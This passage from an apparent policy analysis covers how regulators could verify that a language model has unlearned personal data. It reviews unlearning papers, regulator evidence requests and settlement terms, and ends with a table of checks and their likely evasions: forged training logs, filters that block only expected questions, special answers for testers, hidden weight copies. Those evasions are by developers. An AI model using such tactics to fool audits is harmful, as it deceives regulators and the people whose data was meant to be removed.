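Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) argue in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* that a developer owes people evidence of deletion. They calculate how much unlearning lowers the probability of each text under the model. If the drop is clearly larger for the deleted texts than for the retained ones, they call the deletion auditable. They tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, for auditability, how well the model forgot, how well it kept its other knowledge, and whether outsiders could tell what it had unlearned. No method passed all four tests.

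Their solution gives a regulator little reason for confidence. When a method produces too little evidence, they train the model further to widen the same gap that the audit measures. They then use the original model to generate answers and reject any that the audit would flag. The scores improve, but the model that learned the deleted data is still in use, effectively behind a filter. The developer also calculates the evidence itself, so Joan would have to trust its numbers.

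*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) argues against comparing models with retrained ones, partly because companies can forge the evidence. It proposes that developers instead guarantee a limit on how often a model reveals certain information. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and proposes a statistical test of outputs.

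Alkhatib and colleagues argue that people should prefer a model that trained on their data but has a certified limit on revealing it to one that never trained on the data but may still reveal it. Joan might well agree. But the method they favour sets the limit using a sample of test cases, and the guarantee holds only if later questions resemble that sample. An employer's casual questions probably would, but questions from someone determined to find the arrest would not.

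Certified unlearning limits how much more often a model reveals the arrest than a retrained model would, so the claim that closeness to a retrained model guarantees nothing about outputs is too strong.

### Two proposals for regulators

Hutson and colleagues list what investigators should request from a developer:

- its methods for removing data and for suppressing it, and its deadlines for using them
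- diagrams showing whether it can retrain parts of the model separately
- fingerprints from retraining runs that an outsider could repeat
- the filter rules that it created for each request

The filter rules might be the most revealing evidence in Joan's complaint. If the developer blocked her name the day after she wrote and hasn't trained a model since, it can't have retrained one without her pages. The fingerprints are weaker evidence than they seem, because a forged log can also lead to the right weights.

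Hutson and colleagues also suggest terms for settlements. An order would list the unlearning techniques the developer may use and require tests before and after unlearning. If the developer couldn't comply by the deadline, it would have to delete part or all of the model. Orders could last 20 years and would cover models derived from the original. The developer would have to report each time it unlearned something. A filter could satisfy a duty to control the model's output, but not a duty to delete.

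The threat of deletion gives developers a reason to build models they can correct, but the reason is weak if a model is too valuable to delete. Keeping the two duties separate is more useful, because an investigator would then know whether to test the chatbot's answers or inspect its training.

In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) look beyond deletion requests to the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. They find six ways unlearning might help companies comply: improving accuracy, reducing bias, resisting attacks that extract confidential data, undoing data poisoning, limiting other harmful outputs, and respecting copyright. They want researchers to solve the technical problems and lawmakers to clear up the legal ambiguities, for example when they write technical standards.

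Marino and colleagues note that nobody can feasibly measure how close a large model is to a retrained one, so researchers rely on substitutes such as accuracy, overlap with the original text and membership inference. The right substitute depends on the legal duty. If a company unlearns mislabelled medical images to make a diagnostic system more accurate, a regulator can measure the system's accuracy, and it doesn't matter whether a trace of the images remains. For Joan, a trace could matter a great deal, so the regulator would have to try to extract the arrest from the model.

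On one reading, the Act's rules on training data for high-risk systems apply to the dataset itself, so unlearning wouldn't cure a breach of them. That would make the regulator's job easier, because an inspector can search a dataset directly if the company hands over the one it actually used.

### Checking that a model is gone

If CNIL ordered the developer to destroy the old model, it would have to establish that no copy survived, and it wouldn't have to test what the model had retained. Storage records and interviews with staff would help, but a search could miss a copy of the weights that an engineer had kept on a private drive.

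A regulator might detect a hidden copy if the company used it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes tests that compare models' behavior to judge whether one derives from another. According to the paper, these tests can make a connection plausible but can't prove it. They could still give CNIL grounds to demand the training records of a suspiciously similar new model.

| | Evidence needed | Access needed | Cost | Likely evasion |
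|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | A training log fixed before the complaint, and a dataset without the pages | Dataset, log and saved weights | Up to a second full training run to check every step | Forged steps, or reworded copies of the pages |
| Statistical closeness | A valid proof, and code that follows it | Code, settings and the chosen ε | Expert review; dozens of training runs for a statistical audit | A large ε, or a proof whose conditions the model doesn't meet |
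| Behavioural tests | Answers to a large and varied set of questions | The public chatbot, and ideally the weights | About 3,000 questions per person for each kind of prompt, repeated after every update | Blocking only the expected questions, or giving testers special answers |
| Whole-model deletion | Sworn statements, storage records and a search for copies | Computers, cloud accounts and staff | Fairly low for the regulator, potentially enormous for the company | A hidden copy, or a new model trained on the old one's answers |
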